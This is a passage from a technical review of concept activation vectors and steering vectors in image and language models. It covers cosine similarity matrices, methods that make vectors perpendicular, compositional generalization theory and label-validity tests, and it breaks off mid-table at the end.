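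The models themselves do represent membership. Gangloff trained a linear classifier on the activations for statements such as "$S_3$ is an abelian group" to predict whether they were true. He tested it on structures absent from the training statements, and the false test statements were about objects that belong to the structure's parent. The AUROC was about 0.85 for R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 for R1-Qwen-32B. A classifier trained on word counts reached only 0.20, which is worse than guessing. A version that could use information about the object but not the structure also failed, so the classifier must have used both.

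He then made new concept vectors from questions of the form "Is $S_3$ an abelian group?". He took the activation at the last token of the object's name, before the question mentions the structure, and subtracted the mean for non-instances from the mean for instances. These vectors separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, even for objects he had left out when making them. The original vectors reached 0.44 to 0.52 on the same questions.

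Gangloff concludes that vectors based on mean differences can capture membership if the analyst chooses suitable texts, a suitable token and a suitable mean to subtract. The new vectors differ from the old ones in all three respects, so it is unclear which change matters most. On longer texts about the objects, the new vectors gave the right result in at most two of six closely matched comparisons (for example, the one between $S_3$ and the integers).

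Cosines between the new vectors would still be symmetric, so a similarity matrix can't show that one concept includes another. One alternative is a table of how the examples of each concept score on every vector. Another is a tree. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) extracts a tree of broader and narrower concepts from a model of images and text, then checks it against the "is a" relations in an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field.

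### Agreement between layers

A concept's vector gradually changes direction from layer to layer, while the similarity matrix stays almost the same. Gangloff found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's vectors in adjacent layers. Vectors made from randomly chosen texts changed just as much, so the drift does not depend on the concept. The correlation between the similarity matrices of two layers was 0.98 to 0.99.

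This is possible because much of the drift is the same for all concepts. Rotating every vector in the same way leaves the cosines between them unchanged. Gangloff fitted such a rotation between adjacent layers using three quarters of the concepts. For the remaining quarter, the predicted vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the actual ones, compared with 0.87 to 0.96 when he assumed no change between layers.

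All the layers process the same texts, so each layer's matrix is not a separate confirmation. Similarity that comes from vocabulary can persist from one layer to the next, and so can chance effects of the particular texts used. Gangloff reports a split-half reliability of about 0.70 for a vector in the middle layers. If this is the cosine between vectors from two halves of the texts, the earlier noise model predicts a cosine of about 0.82 between vectors from two full sets. The entries of the matrix would then be about 18% too close to zero, even though the matrices of different layers agree almost perfectly.

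### Comparing lists of neighbours

An earlier study compared each concept's nearest neighbours instead of correlating whole matrices. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, measured what share of a concept's closest neighbours, usually three, were the same in two sets of vectors. They used this overlap to define four measures:

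- *Stability* is the overlap between vectors from different training runs.
- *Robustness* is the overlap after a small change to the data, with noise in the images and 1% of the concept labels flipped.
- *Responsiveness* is the share of neighbours that change when random data replace the images and labels.
- *Faithfulness* is the overlap with the neighbours expected from the concepts' influence on the predicted class. For example, "white body" and "white head" should be close if both make a network more likely to predict "pigeon".

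The standard for comparison was a set of label vectors, one per concept, each recording which training images contain that concept. Two label vectors are similar if their concepts often occur together. Label vectors are always perfectly stable, because the labels don't depend on the training run.

A useful addition is the overlap expected by chance, which is the number of neighbours compared divided by the number of other concepts. The CAVs in the table come from trained classifiers:

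| Dataset | Chance | CAV stability | CAV robustness | CAV faithfulness | Label-vector faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 20 concepts | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, 13 concepts | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

For birds and chest X-rays, the CAVs from two training runs had no more neighbours in common than random lists would have. Raman and colleagues conclude that such vectors fail to capture known relations between concepts. But they trained each CAV against three randomly selected reference concepts, so the negatives differed from one concept to the next. This difference alone could change which CAVs are neighbours, even if the network represented the relations well. Repeating the experiment with the same kind of negatives for every concept would show how much of the problem comes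 from the network.

Concept embedding models are trained to predict concepts and use a learned vector for each one to reach their final answer. Stability was 0.03 for birds and 0.44 for chest X-rays. The coloured digits should have been easy, since each digit always has its own colour, but these models failed to put the matching digit and colour closest together for 13% of concepts, while the CAVs did so for every concept.

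Raman and colleagues count this match as a success because the vectors reflect a relation in the data. By Nicolson and colleagues' standard, it would be a sign of entanglement, since a vector named for a digit also represents a colour. As with the red triangles, the same images illustrate both the digit and its colour, so the match reveals little about the network. The analyst should therefore decide in advance whether similarity between co-occurring concepts would count for or against the labels.

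Raman and colleagues also tested whether the similarities were useful. In their bird experiment, an expert corrects some of the concepts a model predicted for a picture, and the method fills in each remaining concept from the corrected concepts most similar to it. The label vectors improved the final accuracy, while the CAVs and concept embeddings lowered it by up to 10%.

Later work builds the relations into the model. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that concept embedding models fail to capture known relations, and proposes a design that finds narrower concepts within the labelled ones and explicitly represents the links between them. *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends this design to any number of levels. Unlike a matrix of cosines, such a model specifies which concept is broader.

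## What happens when overlapping concept vectors are pulled apart

If two concept vectors overlap only because of how an analyst made them, making them perpendicular should give each one a cleaner meaning. But if the network represents the two concepts along overlapping directions, perpendicular vectors may describe it wrongly. Researchers have tried removing overlap from the network as well as from the vectors.

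### Perpendicular axes inside the network

Most image networks contain normalization layers, which centre and rescale each channel separately. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced one of these layers with a module that first whitens the activations, transforming them so that all channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The module then rotates the space so that images of the first chosen concept score as high as possible on the first axis, images of the second on the second axis, and so on. Rotation preserves the whitening, so the axes stay perpendicular and the scores on them stay uncorrelated.

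With the module, four networks that recognize types of scene stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy after one extra pass through the training data.

These axes are perpendicular by construction, so their cosine matrix would be the identity matrix whatever the network had learned. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the activations of individual images. For seven concepts in an 18-layer network, the average cosine between images of different concepts was about 0.74 with ordinary normalization and 0.05 with concept whitening. This comparison overstates the improvement, since whitening also makes images of the same concept less similar to each other. To correct for that, they divided each value by the similarity within the two concepts, and the average ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35. This ratio equals the cosine between the two concepts' mean activations if every activation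 is first scaled to length 1, so the concepts still overlapped considerably despite having perpendicular axes.

Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to classify the seven concepts, and its ratio was still 0.85. A network can evidently classify concepts well while representing them in similar directions.

Perpendicular axes don't guarantee correct labels either. When the module replaced an early layer, the images with the highest scores on the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. Zhou and Gerych object that the module fits each axis to the average image of a concept, so an "airplane" axis also captures sky. Chen and colleagues had already named "airplane" and "sky" as concepts for which complete decorrelation might be too strict. They suggested giving each group of related concepts several correlated axes and requiring only that axes from different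 groups be perpendicular.

### Moving the vectors and leaving the network alone

Erogullari and colleagues left the network unchanged and adjusted the concept vectors. They minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|_F^2$$

where the rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, scaled to length 1, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $CC^\top$ is then the similarity matrix, and the second term adds up the squares of all its entries off the diagonal. The first term favours vectors that fit the activations of their own concept, which by itself would give the difference in means. With $\alpha = 0$ the vectors stay as they were, and with a very large $\alpha$ they become perpendicular but have little to do with their concepts.

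An analyst can also target particular pairs, such as those with the highest cosines, by multiplying their entries by a number $\beta$ before squaring. With $\beta = 100$, a targeted pair counts 10,000 times as much as an untargeted one. To make sure the vectors still detect their concepts, Erogullari and colleagues monitored the AUROC during the optimization and suggested stopping when it falls too far.

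Pulling overlapping vectors apart can work, as in the earlier example of "red" and "round". The network represented the two concepts in perpendicular directions, but their vectors were (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) because red things were often round. The nearest perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are exactly the true effects. But if the effect of "round" is three times as long, the vectors are (1, 1.8) and (0.6, 3). Rotating them away from each other by equal angles until they are perpendicular raises the cosine of "red" with its true effect from 0.49 to 0.91, but lowers that of "round" from 0.98 to 0.91. The penalty depends only on the angle between the vectors, and that angle doesn't show which of them is contaminated.

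The CelebA results are similar. The optimization started from ordinary vectors for the 40 attributes. After 300 rounds, the similarity matrix resembled the identity matrix, and the average AUROC was only slightly lower than at the start. The average rose at first, and some small values of $\alpha$ gave a higher average than no penalty. For one network, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave both nearly perpendicular vectors and a good AUROC. Among individual attributes, AUROC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair". It rose for some attributes and fell for others in both the block associated with men and the block associated with women.

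The other dataset, FunnyBirds, consists of computer-generated birds with interchangeable parts. Erogullari and colleagues paired each type of beak with a matching type of tail in 70% of cases and with each of the two other tails in 15%. If the four beak types are equally common, the first tail is 55 percentage points more frequent among birds with the first beak than among the rest. Here too the vectors became almost perpendicular and largely kept their AUROC.

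This result is less reassuring than it seems, because some of those vectors should not be perpendicular. Every bird has exactly one of three tail types, so a weighted sum of the three difference-in-means vectors is zero and all three lie in one plane. A plane can contain only two mutually perpendicular directions, so if all three vectors are made perpendicular, at least one must point partly out of the plane, in a direction along which the average activations for the three tail types don't differ. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, this may reduce accuracy only slightly, but the part outside the plane adds nothing to the meaning of "tail".

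AUROC is also an imperfect check because, if the test images contain the same associations as the probe images, a contaminated vector can score well by detecting the wrong concept. The vector for "young" may have lost accuracy because it no longer responds to grey hair, for example, which would suggest that the separation worked. The analyst can test this by measuring AUROC on images in which young and old people have grey hair equally often.

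### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Interventions test more directly whether the new vectors isolate their concepts. Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes a picture as a list of numbers and generates a picture from it. They added the "necktie" vector to the encodings of several faces. The ordinary vector produced neckties but also gave some people a mustache or eyeglasses, while the perpendicular vector produced neckties without these additions. This is encouraging, but it rests on inspecting example pictures rather than counting how often the unwanted features appeared.

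Their second test does have a measured outcome. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, then trained a network to recognize blond hair. The network learned to rely on the timestamp, and its accuracy dropped when every test picture had a timestamp. They also added white boxes to half of the pictures with a timestamp and to 10% of those without.

They then tried to repair the network by removing the part of each activation that lies along the timestamp vector. With the ordinary vector, accuracy improved slightly on pictures with timestamps but fell considerably on clean pictures. The perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both.

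We would expect this collateral damage under the additive model. Suppose 15% of the people are blond. Then 93% of the pictures with a timestamp show blond hair, compared with 10% of those without. Because of this gap, the ordinary timestamp vector contains over 0.8 of the effect of blond hair, and removing it also removes the feature that the network is supposed to use. The problem is smaller for the box, where the gap is 0.4.

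Under the same model, simpler methods should also work. Comparing blond people with a timestamp to blond people without one would remove hair colour from the vector without a penalty term, and joint regression would do something similar. Erogullari and colleagues compared their vectors only with ordinary ones, so their experiment shows that ordinary vectors cause damage but not that perpendicular vectors are the best solution.

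### The estimator and the representation

*ConceptBasis*, by Zhou and Gerych, separates two causes of overlap that are mixed together in the CelebA experiments. They started with a large model that gives matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers. They left this model unchanged and trained two small networks, called adapters, to convert its output into 256 numbers. A language model labelled every picture for 256 attributes, such as colours, materials and shapes. Since there are as many dimensions as attributes, all the vectors could in principle be perpendicular.

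A retrieval test checks whether the vectors can be combined. It takes ten attributes of one picture, adds up each of 278 pictures' scores on the ten corresponding vectors, and checks whether the original picture is among the five with the highest totals. Recall@5 is the share of trials in which it is, and guessing would give 0.02. None of the pictures showed a type of object from the training set.

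| Training of the adapters | How the vectors were made | Root-mean-square overlap | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching captions | group means | 0.171 | 0.572 |
| Matching captions | joint regression | 0.111 | 0.575 |
| Matching captions | joint regression, then exactly perpendicular | 0 | 0.657 |
| Captions, plus a penalty on overlap of group means | group means | 0.124 | 0.620 |
| Captions, plus a penalty on overlap of group means | joint regression | 0.109 | 0.518 |
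| Captions, plus a penalty on overlap of regression vectors (ConceptBasis) | joint regression | 0.057 | 0.728 |
| Captions, plus practice at retrieving pictures by attributes | joint regression | 0.104 | 0.822 |

The top two rows differ only in the estimator, so using group means caused much of the overlap in the first matrix. Training the adapters to separate the regression vectors reduced the overlap to 0.057, slightly less than the 0.0625 expected of random directions in 256 dimensions. This training barely worsened ordinary matching of pictures and captions.

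Reducing overlap did not always improve the vectors. Changing the estimator cut overlap by a third but left Recall@5 unchanged. Optimizing a similarity matrix can also lower the overlap it measures without separating the attributes. Training adapters to reduce overlap between group means lowered that overlap from 0.171 to 0.124, but the regression vectors overlapped as much as before, and retrieval with them got worse.

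Forcing the vectors to be exactly perpendicular afterwards gave a perfect matrix but only about half of the gain in retrieval, because perpendicular vectors can't remove an overlap that remains in the activations. For example, suppose the effects of two concepts on the activations have a cosine of 0.5, so they are 60 degrees apart. If each concept's vector starts out aligned with its effect, rotating both vectors 15 degrees away from each other makes them perpendicular. But each vector still has a cosine of 0.26 with the other concept's effect, so adding one concept to a picture still changes the score for the other. To prevent this, each vector would have to be perpendicular to the other concept's effect, which would lower its cosine with its own concept's effect from 0.97 to 0.87.

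Adapters trained directly on retrieval did best at retrieval, and their vectors overlapped almost twice as much as those of ConceptBasis. They were also better than ConceptBasis at detecting single attributes, with an average AUROC of 0.900 compared with 0.868. Plain group means reached 0.907, which Zhou and Gerych find unsurprising because group means can use correlated attributes as clues. This can't fully explain ConceptBasis's lower score, since the retrieval-trained adapters also used joint regression and scored almost as high as group means. Pushing the vectors to be perpendicular probably also makes detection worse.

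The lower overlap should make it easier to edit one attribute without changing the others. Zhou and Gerych measured this only by the overlap itself. They also note that their labels may contain the language model's mistakes, and that attributes missing from the list can still distort the vectors.

### Concepts that ought to overlap

An identity matrix is the right target only if every pair of concepts should be perpendicular, and some pairs should not be. For example, CelebA has the attributes "no beard" and "goatee". A goatee is a beard, so adding one to a clean-shaven face should lower the face's score for "no beard". If the two vectors are perpendicular, moving along the "goatee" vector leaves that score unchanged.

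Zhou and Gerych merged synonyms such as "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy" before training, because the penalty would otherwise have pushed apart several vectors for one property. The language model had proposed 1,349 phrases. Discarding rare ones and merging synonyms left 303 groups, of which they kept 256. Without this step, a penalty would push "afraid" away from "scared", whose vectors had a cosine of 0.987 in Hollowell's emotion matrix. Some related concepts that aren't synonyms may be inseparable too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats overlap as undesirable but concedes that sentiment and toxicity may be inherently entangled, since toxic text is usually negative.

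Beards and mustaches are harder to judge. Both are facial hair, so a network could reasonably use one direction for what they share. But a person can have either without the other, and someone who adds a mustache to a picture doesn't want a beard as well.

Overlap can also be useful to a network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage, using only a few hundred to a thousand numbers. With so few dimensions, the directions for different words must overlap. They found that this overlap can help when words are correlated, whereas it is usually viewed as noise that the network keeps small and filters out. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, the presence of one helps to reconstruct the other. The months formed a circle, and words of similar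 meaning clustered together. This arrangement was strongest when the autoencoder was small or when training penalized large weights.

In earlier toy models, by contrast, correlated features tended to occupy perpendicular dimensions. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites this finding to justify splitting a concept into a shared part and perpendicular parts for particular settings. The two results are compatible if the arrangement depends on how many dimensions are available. In one of Prieto and colleagues' simulations with 12 features on a circle, the circle disappeared from the weights once the network had 12 dimensions, and each feature got its own perpendicular direction.

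*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made vectors for five personality traits in a language model. "Agreeableness" had cosines of 0.37 with "openness" and −0.55 with "neuroticism". Making all five vectors strictly perpendicular reduced these dependencies but also made steering much less effective. The paper's explanation is that the traits share semantic structure that the model needs for coherent text.

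Deleting concepts from image generators shows the same tension. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) estimated how much each concept's activations overlap with those of other concepts, from 0.27 for "castle" to 0.89 for "dog". Deleting "castle" with one method moved the activations of neighbouring concepts by 76 units on average, while deleting "dog" moved them by 257. The results cover only five concepts, but they fit the idea that some collateral damage comes from how the model represents concepts, which better vectors alone wouldn't prevent.

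If overlap is harmful only between some pairs, the penalty could focus on those pairs. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* shows that, under certain constraints, training some sparse autoencoders pushes features towards perpendicular directions if they are active on the same inputs, but has no such effect on other features, even though this behaviour isn't explicitly specified. An analyst could similarly choose $\beta$ for each pair according to how often the two concepts occur together, after excluding pairs that are related by definition.

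### The argument from new combinations

The strongest theoretical case for perpendicular directions concerns unfamiliar combinations of concepts. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked what activations must look like for classifiers trained on some combinations to work on all of them. Someone who has seen cats on people, for instance, can also recognize a person on a cat.

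They set three requirements. The activation space must have a region for every combination of concepts, the trained classifiers must be right about every combination, and they must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For concepts that are either present or absent, they proved that activations meeting these requirements must be sums of one part per concept, with the effects of different concepts perpendicular to each other, and the converse also holds.

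An example with two concepts shows where the right angle comes from. Suppose the effects of "red" and "round" have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, and each training picture shows an object that is neither red nor round, only red, or both. The training method approaches the classifier with the widest possible margin. That classifier points along the effect of "red", with its boundary halfway, at a score of 0.5. A round object that isn't red scores $c$, so if $c$ is 0.6, the classifier wrongly calls it red.

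If $c$ is 0.3, the classifier is right, but less confident than one trained on objects that are neither red nor round, only red, or only round. This second classifier is perpendicular to the effect of "round", so roundness doesn't affect it. The two training sets lead to different probabilities, which breaks the third requirement. If $c$ is negative, the training sets swap roles, and roundness affects only the second classifier. In this example, correct answers only require a cosine between −0.5 and 0.5, but identical probabilities require a cosine of exactly zero.

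The theorem assumes a fixed network with linear classifiers on top, and it requires that every combination of the concepts can occur. It therefore covers beards and mustaches, which occur in all four combinations, but not goatees and "no beard". It also places no condition on values of the same attribute, such as red and blue or the three tails in FunnyBirds. Uselis and colleagues describe the third requirement as an idealization that may hold only approximately in practice. Perpendicular effects also need at least as many dimensions as concepts, and the autoencoders with 10,000 words had fewer.

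Existing networks only partly fit the theory. In several families of pretrained image models, sums of one part per concept explained 40 to 60% of the relevant variance. The average cosine between the effects of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models that were better described by these sums were also more accurate on new combinations of concepts. This correlation is with the fit of the sums, not the angles between effects, so it doesn't directly show that perpendicular effects improve accuracy.

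The theorem is about effects in the network, not the estimated vectors that a similarity matrix compares. Rotating the vectors until the matrix looks right doesn't enable a network to handle new combinations. It is reasonable to expect small cosines only between concepts that can vary freely, and to treat any overlap that remains after correcting for co-occurrence as a finding about the network.

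### Comparing vectors by their effects

Vectors that overlap can have different effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.60, yet adding the "nervous" vector to a language model made it more nervous and had a smaller effect on carelessness. Removing the overlap between two vectors also doesn't always separate their effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) took vectors for pairs of behaviours and removed from one vector its component along the other, at every layer. Adding the resulting vector still produced the other behaviour at rates of up to 80%. Later layers can evidently connect two behaviours whose vectors are perpendicular.

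In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made a similarity matrix of effects. They started with difference-in-means vectors, such as one contrasting medical text with general text, and used a small sparse autoencoder to split each into up to 16 candidate directions. Language models then interpreted the directions and selected the useful ones. In one case, the medical vector split into separate directions for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

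To compare the directions, the researchers had a language model answer 128 instructions with and without each direction added to its activations. A second model converted every answer into a list of numbers. They then subtracted the unsteered answer's list from the steered answer's list to get the shift each direction caused. Each entry of the matrix is the average cosine between the shifts from two directions. The diagonal shows whether one direction has the same effect across instructions, much like self-similarity in an ordinary matrix.

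In the matrices Hiramatsu and colleagues show for directions derived from unsafe answers in Llama 3.1 8B, the off-diagonal entries were much lower than those on the diagonal. They claim only that the directions are independent in their effects, not that they are perpendicular. Even this claim needs care, because some of the separation in the matrix comes from how the directions were selected. The language models that selected them were told to keep only distinct concepts. When the researchers applied the same selection to randomly chosen difference vectors, it accounted for part of the gain in consistency, though usually not all of it.

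A matrix of effects also depends on the model that converts answers into numbers. If those numbers mostly reflect topic, a vector that changes politeness and one that changes honesty could look alike. The matrix is also symmetric, because its entries are cosines, so it can't show one-sided side effects. A table of how much each vector changes each measured trait would show, for example, that the nervousness vector increases carelessness but the carelessness vector doesn't increase nervousness.

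*Concept Boundary Vectors*, an older proposal, changes how the analyst finds the vectors and treats differences in overlap as information. It pairs activations of one concept with the nearest activations of another, so that the pairs mark the boundary between the two. It then looks for the single direction most similar to the differences within these pairs. For handwritten digits, the cosines between these vectors varied more than those between vectors from trained classifiers. The vector that turns a 7 into a 0 was similar to the one that turns a 9 into a 0, but not to the one that turns a 6 into a 0. Some overlap is expected, because all these vectors lead to the same digit. If the digits' means were equally far apart, any two differences between means that lead to the same digit would have a cosine of 0.5, so there would be no reason to push it towards zero.

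The boundary vectors also influenced the network's output more than the classifiers' vectors did. Adding the vector from 3 to 2 to the vector from 2 to 1 gave something close to the vector from 3 to 1 more often with boundary vectors than with the classifiers' vectors. Differences in means always pass this test exactly because the middle term cancels, but the paper doesn't include them in the comparison.

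## Other tests of whether a vector matches its label

A similarity matrix covers only the concepts on its list, so low cosines don't guarantee that a vector has the right label. In *Probing the Probes*, which compares several ways of making vectors for 148 kinds of object, lower cosines did not mean more accurate labels. Vectors trained to mark the region an object occupies had the highest average cosine with one another, 0.336, but were the best at recognizing objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. Using the same weights at every position in the picture lowered the average cosine to 0.055 but raised accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds only from 59% to 61%.

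### Accuracy on held-out examples

The simplest test is whether the vector separates new examples with the concept from new examples without it. The vector fails if its accuracy on a balanced test set is about 50%. High accuracy is harder to interpret, because a vector for something that usually accompanies the concept can also achieve it.

*Probing the Probes* shows this with vectors made without any examples of the concept. For "horse", the researchers trained one classifier on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They collected 50 horse-free pictures that this classifier had mistaken for horses, and trained a second classifier to separate them from other horse-free pictures. Over all 148 concepts, the second kind of classifier averaged 74% accuracy at recognizing the concept, compared with 81% for the first kind. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than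 the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet".

The experiment shows that a vector can do well on an accuracy test even if none of its training pictures contain the concept. The researchers conclude that ordinary vectors rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept, such as grass in pictures of horses. But the way they selected the pictures could produce the same result even if the vectors didn't rely on such things. Suppose the first vector were a perfect horse direction, and horse-free pictures varied along it by chance. The classifier's mistakes would be the pictures furthest along that direction, so a second classifier trained on them would find the same direction.

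In another, more direct experiment, they replaced the background of each test picture with a random picture that did not contain the concept. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary classifiers and from 80% to 54% for differences in means. This suggests that both kinds of vector depend on the background, though the network itself may also be worse at recognizing a horse pasted into a kitchen. An analyst can check this by testing whether the network's own predictions stay the same when the background changes.

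In the same study, vectors from classifiers kept improving as the researchers added probe images, while differences in means levelled off early. A few pictures of horses on beaches can move a classifier's boundary but barely change an average.

### Scoring the other concepts' examples

An analyst can apply the graded version of Nicolson and colleagues' definition of entanglement to every vector $i$ and every concept $j$ by calculating the AUROC:

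$$A_{ij} = P\left(v_i \cdot a_j^{+} > v_i \cdot a_j^{-}\right)$$

where $a_j^{+}$ and $a_j^{-}$ are the activations of a random positive and a random negative example of concept $j$. The diagonal of this table is the accuracy test. An entry away from the diagonal that is far from 0.5 means that the vector also responds to another concept. Unlike a matrix of cosines, the table can be asymmetric.

In the earlier example of portraits, everyone with a necktie was a man, and the vectors for "male" and "necktie" had a cosine of 0.65. If each concept's effect has length 1 and the noise in every direction has a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROCs are:

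| Vector | Men against women, all without neckties | Men with neckties against men without |
|---|---|---|
| male | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| necktie | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The "necktie" vector responds quite strongly to men, while the "male" vector responds only weakly to neckties. So the "necktie" label needs correcting. The cosine between the two vectors could not show which label was wrong.

The result depends on the test images. If the right-hand column compared everyone with a necktie to everyone without one, the entry for "male" would be 0.80 instead of 0.61. Even a perfect "male" vector would get 0.73 on that comparison, because all the people with neckties are men. For each entry, the row's concept should therefore be equally common in the positive and negative examples. Balancing the examples this way is too much work for a whole matrix of forty concepts, but it is feasible for the few pairs with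 suspicious cosines.

Correlations between scores also differ from cosines between vectors in real models. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) made vectors for four contrasts, including happy versus sad and interested versus bored, in eight language models. The cosines between vectors ranged from −0.45 to 0.54, with a median absolute value of 0.26. They then asked the models to rate their own states and measured the scores at the start of each answer. The correlations between scores had a lower median absolute value, 0.15, but a wider range, from −0.85 to 0.79, so a table of cosines would not have shown the strongest of these relations.

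They also compared each rating with all four vectors. The rating was most strongly associated with the vector for its own concept in only 9 of 32 cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a rise of one standard deviation in the "interested" score went with a rise of 0.77 standard deviations in the happiness rating, compared with 0.10 for the "happy" score. Martorell and Bianchi attribute this to the ratings rather than the vectors, because the vectors had passed two other tests. But those tests checked each vector only on its own concept. One could test whether the vectors are specific by having the models write happy, interested, focused and impulsive responses and scoring each kind on all four vectors.

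### Location in the picture

In an image network, a concept vector has one entry for every channel at every position. Nicolson and colleagues reshape the flattened vector by channel and position, then calculate its length across the channels at each position, which they call the spatial norm. A position with a spatial norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the vector's score or its TCAV slope.

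When the probe images for "red" had red objects only on the left, the norms were high on the left and near zero elsewhere, so "red on the left" would have been a better label. This dependence on location can affect explanations. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes defined partly by location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "striped on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "striped on the right" often had no significant influence.

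In the melanoma classifier, the vectors for clinical findings were strongest in the centre of the picture, where the lesion is. In the earlier layers, the "dark corners" vector was strongest in the corners, as it should be, unlike the "dark borders" vector described earlier, which was strongest at the top. In later layers, the difference between positions was smaller and the accuracy for both concepts was lower, so the earlier layers seem to represent these two concepts better.

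Spatial norms can show that a vector doesn't match its label, but they are weak evidence that it does. All the clinical findings concern the lesion, so a vector labelled as one of them would be strongest in the centre even if it really represented melanoma. Averaging over many fits can also hide a problem, because some vectors may favour the left and others the right.

Heat maps show which parts of a picture contribute to its score. *Probing the Probes* multiplies the vector and the picture's activations entry by entry, then adds up the channels at each position. If the classifier's constant $b$ is spread evenly over the positions, the map's values add up to the classifier's full output.

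For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the picture. The researchers suspect that this corner helps identify outdoor photographs, perhaps because it usually contains sky. They were surprised that the maps did not highlight the rest of the sky, and suggest that the network can encode absolute positions because of how it treats the edges of a picture. The pattern was much less common when they used the same weights at every position.

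For ordinary classifiers, an average of 16% of the positive contributions came from the region with the object, compared with 23% for vectors trained to mark that region. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how much of the picture the objects cover. Heat maps are also less precise than they look. Each position in a late layer receives information from a large part of the picture, so a bright spot on a car may partly reflect the road around it.

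### Several layers

If vectors from two layers represent the same concept, one might expect them to have the same effect on the network. Let $f$ be the part of the network between the two layers. Nicolson and colleagues call the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ consistent if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2$$

for every activation $a$ in the earlier layer. They prove that this is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function, a constant and a function that repeats itself with every step of $v_1$.

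Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet this condition. A ReLU unit leaves 2 and 3 unchanged, so a step from 2 to 3 raises its output by 1. But it turns both −2 and −1 into 0, so a step from −2 to −1 doesn't change its output. No single $v_2$ can match both cases. For "striped" in a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues searched for the $v_2$ that came closest to matching $v_1$, and some error always remained. The error was larger for the ordinary "striped" vectors, and largest for vectors made from random images.

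The same concept can therefore get contradictory TCAV scores in different layers. In one network trained on Elements, "cross" appeared to have a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were right on more than 93% of test images in every layer. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to influence "tiger" and "leopard" in the penultimate layer but not in earlier ones, although the classifier for "striped" was more than 96% accurate in all the layers tested.

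To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score. It is 1 if the significant TCAV scores from all layers are on the same side of the score for random vectors, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% of those in ImageNet had a consistency score of 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of their significant TCAV scores were on the opposite side from the rest.

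Such a contradiction is a good reason not to generalize about whether the network uses the concept. It is weaker evidence against the label, because both vectors may detect crosses well even if small steps along them have different effects. Agreement is not strong evidence for the label either, as the melanoma classifier showed.

A stricter test uses a concept whose effect on the model's outputs is known. ImageNet has over a hundred classes for dog breeds, so a step along a "dog" vector should raise their outputs more than those of other classes. In the layer that *Probing the Probes* mainly studied, the TCAV scores were about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes. In several late layers, the scores showed no clear difference, even though classifiers are usually more accurate in later layers. Choosing the layer with the highest classifier accuracy can therefore be a mistake.

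### New settings

A vector may depend on a peculiarity of its probe dataset, so researchers should test it on examples from other sources. Scherbakov and colleagues searched for all 1,036 of their concept pairs in 128,000 real conversations with chatbots and 128,000 pieces of web text. For each side of each pair, they took the 128 strongest-scoring texts and had a language model check whether the highlighted words clearly expressed the concept.

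Every pair had at least one confirmed example in all three model families. Between 1,025 and 1,030 pairs had at least 16, and between 920 and 953 had at least 64. Contrasts of style, such as formality and casualness, had the most examples, and specialized contrasts, such as safe memory access and memory errors, had the fewest.

A test that requires only one confirmed example is easy to pass by chance. If 1% of all texts expressed a concept, 128 texts drawn at random would include at least one of them 72% of the time. Sixteen examples among the 128 would be very unlikely by chance for such a concept, but not for a common one like formality. A good control would have the same judge check random texts and the texts that score highest on a neighbouring vector. If the top texts for the "empathy" vector included as many examples of warmth as those for the "warmth" vector, that would support a broader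 label for both.

It is also useful to reverse an association from the training data. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* does this for grammatical number, meaning whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In training, 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases such as "The grandfather", and 95% of plural ones were in phrases with a relative clause, such as "The boys that the father visits". The test sets either kept this association, removed it or reversed it. These are the accuracies in one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, with a hypothetical detector of relative clauses for comparison:

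| Vector | Association kept | Removed | Reversed |
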